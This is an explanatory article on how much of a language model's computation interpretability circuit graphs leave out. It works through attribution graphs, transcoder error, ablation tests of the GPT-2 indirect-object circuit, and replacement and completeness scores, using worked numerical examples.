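# How much of a language model's computation circuit graphs leave out

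## What a circuit graph shows and what it can leave out

A circuit graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model took to turn a text into an output. The nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and the arrows represent the effect of one piece on another. These diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. A widely used kind is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues presented in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for models built by the AI company Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic released open software for drawing these graphs. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

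Part of the effect on the model's output always runs through things a circuit graph does not explain, and the finished drawing, a few labelled boxes joined by arrows, gives little sense of how large that part is. The gaps arise at different stages of building the graph, so it helps to go through the process from the beginning.

### How a transformer predicts a token

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, or long list of numbers, called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of a running total at that token's position, called the residual stream. Each later layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the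 residual stream at the final position by one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are raw scores called logits, which the model then converts into probabilities.

Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and each head has a QK circuit, which computes how much weight to give each earlier position (the attention pattern), and an OV circuit, which copies a linearly transformed version of the residual stream from those positions to the current one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. They multiply the input by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

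A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. This makes neurons a problem as nodes in a circuit graph, though they would be the obvious choice. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

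### Features and the error that comes with them

The standard response is to train a second, much wider network that re-expresses the model's activations in units that are easier to read. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the calculation has two lines. Given an activation vector x, the SAE computes

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E, D, b and c are learned parameters, and f is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises the SAE for having many active (nonzero) entries in z. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature adds to x̂ when it is active. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that z is often 32 or more times as long as x, which leaves room for each feature to stand for one concept. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the full equation is x = x̂ + e, where e is the part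 of x that the features don't capture.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the MLP layer got from its input to its output. A transcoder describes that step by learning to reproduce the MLP's output y from its input. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that the link between an earlier feature and a later one through a real MLP depends on the input, because the MLP is nonlinear. If a transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct link between the two features has a fixed weight, which is the product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later one's input direction.

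A per-layer transcoder reconstructs the output of one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature contributes to the output of its own MLP layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features in the graph. Both leave some reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. About 88 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

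Some single neurons are interpretable. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features are close copies of one neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies account for roughly half of all feature activity. On an interpretability test, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when only their strongest activations counted, but clearly worse over their whole range. The features that matched no neuron varied more between training runs, so two transcoders for the same model may well give graphs with partly different nodes.

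### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the construction with an invented acronym. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The tokeniser treats "DAG" as one token, so there is only one prediction to explain.

Researchers first train the transcoder, once per model, on a large and varied body of text. They can then run the model with every MLP output replaced by its reconstruction ŷ, which is called the replacement model. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, and the errors compound. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

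A graph built on that model could explain an output that the original never gave. So, for the prompt under study, researchers compute the error e = y − ŷ at each layer and position and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, the measures of size by which the model divides the residual stream, at their values on this prompt. This produces the local replacement model, whose activations and logits match the original's exactly.

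This exact match is not evidence that the features account for the output, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any ŷ. If a transcoder output zero everywhere, its error would be the whole MLP output, and a local replacement model built from it would still complete the acronym with "DAG" at the original probability, even though no feature had explained anything. The evidence is how much of the effect passes through features and how much comes from the error terms, which the replacement and completeness scores try to measure. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also points out that the match holds only for the one input, since the error terms are specific to that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at a point and diverges from it further away.

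What the freezing buys is linear arithmetic. The graph has four types of node: token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. For a feature s and a later node t, the edge weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the effect on t of one unit of s, added up over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The incoming edges of a feature sum exactly to its input before the activation function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "DAG" receives 4 from features for "Digital", 3 from features for "Analytics", 1 from a feature for acronyms and 2 from error nodes. The edges account for all 10 units of its input. A fifth of that input still comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

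Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore rank nodes and edges by their influence on the output, counting all paths, and delete the weakest. With the default settings in *Circuit Tracing*, pruning keeps about one node in ten and one edge in 500. Some selection can also happen before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes incoming edges for at most 7,500 feature nodes per graph, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

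To label a remaining feature, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, then writes a short description. This is easy for features tied to a particular word, which are common in early layers, and for features that promote a particular output, which are common in late ones. Features in the layers between are more abstract and take more work. Even the easy labels tend to be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be.

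The last step is to group related features. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital", each to the word in a different form or context. Only the word's initial D matters here, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them by hand into one box, called a supernode.

The graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the right initial in the right place, which then promote "DAG". Other features register that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there. To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations in the original model, one group of features at a time. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for outputs beginning with DA, as expected from the graph. Suppressing the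 group for the letter A had little effect on the output until they increased the strength of the suppression fivefold, partly because that group holds only one feature. They kept the attention patterns frozen, so these tests cannot reveal a mistake about attention.

### Five kinds of omission

Things can drop out of such a graph in five ways.

1. An error node holds what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and one token position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops there.
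2. Pruned nodes and edges had little influence one by one, and the readable version of the graph lacks them. Their combined effect may still be considerable.
3. Some features are in the graph without a label, or with one that is too broad or simply wrong. The arrows may then be correct while the account a reader gives of them is false.
4. The graph follows what an attention head moved from one position to another, but not why the head gave weight to that position. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through attention patterns.
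5. Only active features become nodes, although an output can depend on a feature having stayed silent. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and a default graph of a confident answer would not show that group at all.

Some of these gaps are easier to notice than others. Error nodes appear in the full graph with weights that can be added up, and the influence lost to pruning can also be calculated. A wrong label is harder to notice because it changes none of the numbers. Attention patterns and inactive features have no nodes, so a graph could have no error nodes and still lack the decisive step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the omission of attention by splitting the score behind an attention weight into contributions from pairs of features,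 one at each of the two positions. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, now offers a version of circuit tracing that covers attention.

A graph can also be wrong without omitting anything, if the transcoder computes the right values in a different way from the original model. Mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the two models agree under intervention, is separate from how much the graph covers.

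Published diagrams show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues choose that part by hand, often leaving out components they consider necessary but boring, and they deliberately do not measure how much of the output it explains. Lindsey and colleagues publish cases where their graphs gave satisfying insight, which they estimate happened for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

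### A graph for one prompt and a circuit for a task

Much of the earlier literature uses "circuit" more broadly, to mean the set of components a model uses for a whole type of problem, such as working out which of two people received an object. These components are usually attention heads and whole MLP layers. Researchers look for such a circuit using many prompts with the same pattern. They judge its faithfulness and completeness by disabling everything outside the circuit, or parts of the circuit itself, and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

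The software that Hanna and colleagues describe can build an attribution graph from a single prompt, without a dataset, but the graph is valid only for that prompt. The error terms and attention patterns are specific to the prompt, and a different acronym might activate different features, so the "DAG" graph doesn't support claims about acronyms in general. Ameisen and colleagues would like units and connections that hold on every input, and they consider it a shortcoming that their graphs are only locally valid. They also tried reading the transcoder's fixed weights directly, without using a prompt. Many of the largest weights connected features with no clear relation to each other, and some connected features that are never active together, so those connections play no part in what the model does.

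A circuit found for a whole task can leave out differences between individual prompts. Ge and colleagues traced the small model GPT-2 on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and on the same sentence with the first two names swapped. The right answer is "Mary" both times, and earlier work had treated the two versions as one task. The new graphs largely agreed with the circuit already known for that task, but they also showed small differences in mechanism between the two word orders.

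## Testing a circuit by removing parts: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Ge and colleagues checked their graphs against a known circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A circuit of whole heads has no error nodes to add up, so researchers can find what it leaves out only by disabling parts of the model. Wang and colleagues proposed three such tests, for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and most later circuit studies use some version of them.

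### How GPT-2 small picks the name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

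A model can solve the task with a simple procedure that collects the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. To find the heads that carry out this procedure, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. They replaced the signal from one head to one later component with its value from the three-name copy, while holding the other heads at their original values. A sharp drop in the logit difference meant that the link between the head and the component mattered.

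Three name mover heads have the largest positive effect on the output. At the end of the sentence they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Earlier in the circuit, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) make the name movers attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The induction heads get part of their input from previous token heads.

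This account of the circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left them all running in every experiment on the circuit. In a separate check, they disabled the MLPs one at a time and found that only the first was essential. But when they disabled every MLP after the first at once, the model could no longer do the task. The tests described below can't detect this omission because the MLPs run in both the full model and the isolated circuit.

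### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed a head by mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as where a name belongs, but removes information about which name it is. They had also tried zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value.

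When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over. Some had made a small positive contribution before, and one of the negative name movers now had a positive effect. They picked the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class, and called them backup name mover heads. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four vary, and one seems to copy the subject instead of the indirect object.

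Wang and colleagues didn't know how the compensation works. They guessed that it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. An experiment that removes one head at a time from an otherwise intact model can easily miss a backup, since the backup has little effect until the main heads are removed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

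The quantity m(X) is the average logit difference when the heads in X run normally and all other heads are mean-ablated. M is the full model and C is the circuit.

Faithfulness compares the circuit on its own with the full model:

|m(M) − m(C)|

The 26-head circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness compares them again after the same damage to both. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

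|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". If the model has a spare part that the circuit lacks, removing the right K will disable the circuit and leave the model working. A circuit of this size has far too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built up one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. Random subsets and whole classes gave small scores. The greedy search found sets with scores up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The sets mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern, and the paper leaves them unexplained.

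Minimality is a check for passengers. For each head v in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit heads such that

|m(C∖(K∪{v})) − m(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is there because of heads like the backups, which make a difference only once the name movers are gone. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is not a high bar.

Faithfulness needs to be checked alongside the other tests because it can favor an incomplete circuit. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name mover heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so a researcher using faithfulness alone would have preferred it. Removing random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

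The circuit helped predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, and GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences didn't contain, so the published circuit doesn't fully explain the error it helped predict.

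### The same tests as ratios

Researchers now usually put faithfulness on a scale with two fixed points, the full model M and the empty circuit ∅, in which every component is ablated:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m can be any measure of performance on the task. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Completeness is the same ratio for the model with the circuit taken out:

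F(M∖C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses both ratios and describes a perfect circuit as one with faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The ideal completeness under ablation is 0 because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. Attribution graphs have a different completeness score, which is calculated from edge weights without removing anything and has an ideal value of 1.

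An OR gate gives the smallest example of an incomplete circuit, and Wang and colleagues also used it to motivate their test. Suppose a model outputs 1 if component A or component B is active, and both are active on the task. Then m(M) = 1 for the full model, and m(∅) = 0 when both components are ablated. The proposed circuit {A} outputs 1 on its own, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing A from the model doesn't change the output, because B is still active, so the completeness ratio is also 1, the worst possible value. The circuit {A, B} also has faithfulness 1, but its completeness ratio is 0 because the model outputs 0 when both components are removed.

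This ratio is a weaker test than the original, which compares circuit and model under every partial removal. Suppose the output also requires a third component D, so that the model computes "D and (A or B)". The circuit {A, D} has faithfulness 1. Removing it from the model leaves B without D, so the output drops to 0 and the completeness ratio is a perfect 0, even though the circuit is missing B. Removing only A from both would reveal the gap, because the circuit would fail and the model would still work. The crude version of the GPT-2 circuit has a similar structure, with name movers as A, backups as B and S-inhibition heads as D. Wang and colleagues could catch the difference by removing the name movers as a class.

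### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the usual search methods systematically miss OR gates. If so, the missing backups are more than an accident of one study. They treat a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs; in an OR gate, any one input is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

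Searches for circuits intervene in one of two directions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces a signal with its value on a corrupted prompt, for instance one with a different name, to see whether the output breaks. Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores a signal from the normal one, to see whether the right output comes back. Applied to one input at a time, they have opposite weaknesses:

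| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the output breaks, so the search finds every input | nothing comes back, because the other inputs are still corrupted |
| OR | nothing breaks, because another input is still intact | the output comes back, so the search finds every input |
| ADDER | the output weakens | the output partly recovers |

Most circuit searches use noising, which can miss one or both inputs to an OR gate, depending on the search method. ACDC, a greedy method, tests edges one at a time and permanently deletes those that seem not to matter. In an OR gate, it deletes the first input it tests, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over all edges at once, also keeps only one input, and the mask's starting values determine which. Edge attribution patching (EAP) misses both because it uses gradients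 to estimate each edge's effect while all the others stay intact. Chen and colleagues confirmed these results in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads, where they could set up each type of gate by choosing the activation function.

The proposed remedy is to run every search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising count as OR edges, and those found by both count as ADDER edges. This sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. If one returns many more than the other, ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

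Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task and two others, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit hurt the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising, as one would expect if the combined circuit had picked up more of the backups. The difference was largest for EAP. Combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 5,000 edges on the indirect-object task, two circuits found by noising differed in more edges, on average, than two found by the combined method: about 510 more for Edge Pruning, 127 for ACDC and about 15 for EAP.

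In the indirect-object circuit, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates join a model's backup components.

The combined circuits scored about the same on faithfulness as the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage. Their proofs also assume that each gate feeds directly into the output. Their completeness test removes the whole circuit, which can fail to reveal a missing branch when gates come in series, as in "D and (A or B)".

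### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is the result of one particular way of running the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing an ablation experiment, including whether to remove whole nodes or single edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

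They then varied the ablation method on the indirect-object circuit. Removing edges instead of nodes gave much higher faithfulness. Replacing activations with values from a single three-name sentence (resample ablation) gave lower scores than using an average, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Scores also fell when they ablated at every token position rather than only outside the positions the circuit specifies. With edge ablation at the circuit's own positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the stripped-down model's output favored the right name more strongly than GPT-2's did. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version arguably best matches what they proposed.

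Scores were also higher when the subject's name came first ("When John and Mary...") than when it came second, and they rose with the number of three-name sentences in the average. They also depended on whether the ratio was taken before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues also took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, which gave substantially higher figures. For example, suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a ratio of 98%, while averaging the separate ratios of 75% and 1,000% gives 538%.

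The actual scores also varied widely between prompts. Some were in the tens of thousands of percent, and the interquartile range reached 50%. A circuit can therefore have a good average score while doing far too little on some prompts and far too much on others.

Measurement noise is only part of the explanation. The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to contain. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of the model's edges carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with the positions from another input, which are identical, so the edge looks unnecessary. In an earlier benchmark, the edge counted as part of the true circuit, and three search methods scored lower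 because they missed it. Those methods used resampling, and all three got perfect scores when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that resampling requires.

Replacing a head's output with its average over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. The 26-head circuit therefore covers how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over another name, but not what makes it produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation, which sets the output to zero instead, for anyone who wants to include that mechanism.

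Some findings are less sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that infers from examples that it should add one to every sum. The model went back to ordinary addition whether the relevant heads were ablated with zeros, with mean values, or with a replacement chosen separately for each prompt.

### Benchmarks and tests since 2025

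One response has been to standardise the choices. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of four tasks, including indirect objects, in which every prompt has a set counterfactual prompt to supply the replacement activations. It plots normalised faithfulness against circuit size for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The area under the curve, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), rewards methods that find components that help the model do the task. The area between the curve and 1, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is meant to reward methods that find every component with a strong effect, whether helpful or harmful, and its best score is 0.

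For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. EAP scored 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it searched with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual activations, which gives searches that use them an advantage. The scores are now comparable with one another, but they all measure performance under one ablation. Both metrics are also based only on faithfulness, so a method doesn't score better for finding the second branch of an OR gate, which adds edges without improving the circuit's performance.

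Other papers have adopted these conventions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used both metrics, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) treats the counterfactual ablation as standard. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods that correctly find components with a negative effect, because including them lowers faithfulness. GPT-2's negative name movers are such components.

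Other work reports several tests side by side. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists faithfulness, sufficiency, completeness and size, and compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit beat all of its random sets, but a random set of edges is unlikely to do a task at all. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits on six criteria, on the grounds that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. For one criterion, it repeats the test with paraphrases, distracting text and swapped names.

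*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a workable compromise. It says that causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling, was much harder to pass, but that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. As a further check, it reports that removing the parts identified as important makes performance collapse.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether faithfulness identifies the better circuit. The study made many equal-sized variants of published circuits, including the indirect-object one, by swapping some of their edges for others. One variant counted as better than another if its top answer agreed more often with the intact model's on new prompts, under resample ablation. The study measured faithfulness by how close a variant's whole output distribution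 was to the model's. In pairs of indirect-object variants, the worse one scored higher on faithfulness in 6.1% of cases with resample ablation, 24.7% with mean ablation and 19.5% with zero ablation.

The problem also appeared among circuits found by automated searches. Across four tasks in pretrained models, the worse circuit scored higher under resampling in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those cases lost less than two percentage points of agreement on average, so many of the mistakes were small. With zero ablation they could be much larger, about 15 points for the misranked indirect-object variants. An ablation test also determined which circuit counted as better, and a circuit can match the model's answers without matching how the model reaches them.

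Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which replacing the signals that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit changes what those components compute. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had persistently ranked in the wrong order and restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 pairs, they found a selection that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. For 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough, typically the connections into a single component. Some of the restored inputs may carry information about the task, and others may only keep the rest of the circuit working normally. Geng and colleagues propose that future searches represent such dependencies explicitly and test whether their sources belong in the circuit.

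## Measuring the error share of an attribution graph

Researchers can use an attribution graph's edge weights alone to calculate how much of the effect on the output comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this, the replacement score and the completeness score. By contrast, researchers had to disable parts of GPT-2 to find the gaps in its indirect-object circuit.

Both scores use influence, a measure that includes indirect routes to the output. Adding up only the error edges that lead directly to it would miss some of the errors' effect. For example, an error at layer 3 may feed a feature at layer 5, which then feeds the output. The edge from that feature to the output looks fully explained, but part of what it carries came from the error.

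### From edge weights to influence

The calculation is easiest to follow on a graph small enough to work out by hand. In this invented example, L is the logit of the output token, A and B are features, x is a prompt token, and the three errors are separate nodes.

| Node | Inputs |
|---|---|
| L | +6 from B, −2 from A, +2 from an error |
| B | +3 from A, +1 from an error |
| A | +4 from x, +1 from an error |

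The method first takes the absolute value of each input to a node and divides it by the sum of those values. For L, the sum is 10 units, of which 60% comes from B, 20% from A and 20% from the error. B gets 75% of its input from A and 25% from an error. A gets 80% from x and 20% from an error.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on L is the sum over all paths from that node to L. A reaches L directly, with a strength of 0.2, and also through B, with a strength of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Its influence is 0.65. The token x reaches L only through A, so its influence is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The following table sorts the paths by their number of edges:

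| Source | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | Influence on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.45 | – | 0.65 |
| x | – | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| the three errors | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Tokens and errors are the only nodes without inputs, so every path traced back from L ends at one or the other. Their influences sum to 1 (0.52 + 0.48).

For a graph with thousands of nodes, researchers do the same calculation with matrices. Let N be the matrix whose entry in row v and column u is u's share of v's input. Then N² contains the summed strengths of all two-edge paths, N³ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. The matrix of total influence is

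T = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. (Ameisen and colleagues call these matrices A and B, which in this example are the names of features.) The shortcut on the right works because multiplying I + N + N² + … by I − N cancels every term except I. The series also comes to an end, since edges run only from earlier steps of the computation to later ones. In the example, no path has more than three edges, so N⁴ is zero.

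Real graphs usually have several output nodes, one for each likely next token. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the influence on each node and average the results, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. By default, the software that Hanna and colleagues describe adds tokens from most to least likely until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

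The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens. It equals the probability that a random walk backwards from L ends at a token rather than an error. At each node, the walk moves to one of that node's inputs, with probabilities equal to their shares, and it stops when it reaches a token or an error. In the example, the score is 0.52, so 48% of walks end at an error.

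The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node v, let f(v) be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features, and let i(v) be its influence on the output, with the output itself counted as 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the score as a weighted average of f:

completeness = Σ i(v) f(v) / Σ i(v)

In the example, L, B and A have shares of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80 and weights of 1, 0.60 and 0.65. The score is (0.80 + 0.45 + 0.52) / 2.25 = 1.77 / 2.25 = 0.79.

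This average covers only nodes that have inputs. A program could also include the token and error nodes, which would each count as fully explained because they receive nothing from any error. Their influences sum to 1, so including them would add 1 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction and raise the score to 2.77 / 3.25 = 0.85. Including error nodes would therefore raise a score that is meant to penalise them. Two programs' completeness scores are comparable only if both average over the same kinds of node.

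The two scores are closely related. Error influence enters the graph through the inputs of particular nodes, and adding it up over those nodes gives the total error influence, which is 1 minus the replacement score. The 2.25 at the bottom of the fraction is the average number of edges in a backward walk. It follows that

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / average path length

which in the example is 0.48 / 2.25 = 0.21. The left side is the chance of hitting an error at a typical step, and the replacement score depends on the chance of hitting one anywhere along the way. A graph with long paths can therefore have a high completeness score and a poor replacement score.

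The scores can also disagree about which loss is worse. Suppose that feature A counts as an error too, for instance because nobody can tell what it represents:

| What counts as error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| the three error nodes | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| the error nodes and A | 0 | 0.375 |
| the error nodes and B | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Every path from x to L goes through A, so without A the replacement score is 0. The completeness score is still 0.375 because L gets 60% of its input from B, which is a feature, even though all of B's input now comes from errors. Losing B instead leaves one path intact, from x through A to L, so the replacement score stays above 0. The completeness score is lower than when A is lost, because L gets only 20% of its input from a feature.

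### What the absolute values hide

Taking absolute values changes how large an error looks. The signed inputs to L are +6, −2 and +2, which sum to 6. The error is the +2, a third of that total. The absolute values sum to 10, so the error's share is only a fifth, and the scores use this smaller share.

The signed and unsigned shares can differ much more when large inputs cancel. If B contributed +60 to L and A contributed −56, the total would still be 6 and the error would still supply a third of it, but the error's unsigned share would be 2 out of 118, or less than 2%. Someone who saw only the scores would think the error hardly mattered to L.

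In the original example, the signed shares are 100% for B, −33% for A and 33% for the error. Signed shares can't serve as probabilities in a backward walk because some can be negative. They are also undefined if the inputs sum to zero. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edge weights to zero instead of making them positive. This choice affects the result too, since in the example it removes the edge from A to L and gives a replacement score of 0.45 and a completeness score of 0.76.

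Influence is also an imperfect guide to the effect of removing a feature. In the example, A has more influence than B, but removing B would reduce L's input from 6 to 0, while removing A would reduce it only to 3.5, provided that B's activation falls in proportion to its input. A suppresses L directly but promotes it through B. These two effects partly cancel, but the influence calculation adds their magnitudes.

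On real prompts, influence predicts the effects of ablation reasonably well. Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. They also compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the earlier one, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Influence has no sign, so they used the absolute size of each effect, and a feature that suppressed another would count in favour of the measure even if the graph showed it promoting that feature. Both tests ablated features, so they are less direct evidence about the influence of error nodes.

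### Why longer paths score worse

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer research model completes with "telephone". They made one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, as did the per-layer transcoders combined.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
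|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness score, but the per-layer graph has a much worse replacement score, with nearly two thirds of the influence on the output starting at errors. This is because its paths are longer, which gives each path more chances to include an error. The relation between the scores implies an average path of about 2.9 edges in the per-layer graph and 2.0 in the cross-layer graph.

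(These figures also indicate which nodes entered the average. If tokens and errors had been included, a completeness score of 0.80 would imply an average path of about one edge in the cross-layer graph, with almost nothing passing through a feature. Ameisen and colleagues presumably averaged only over nodes with inputs.)

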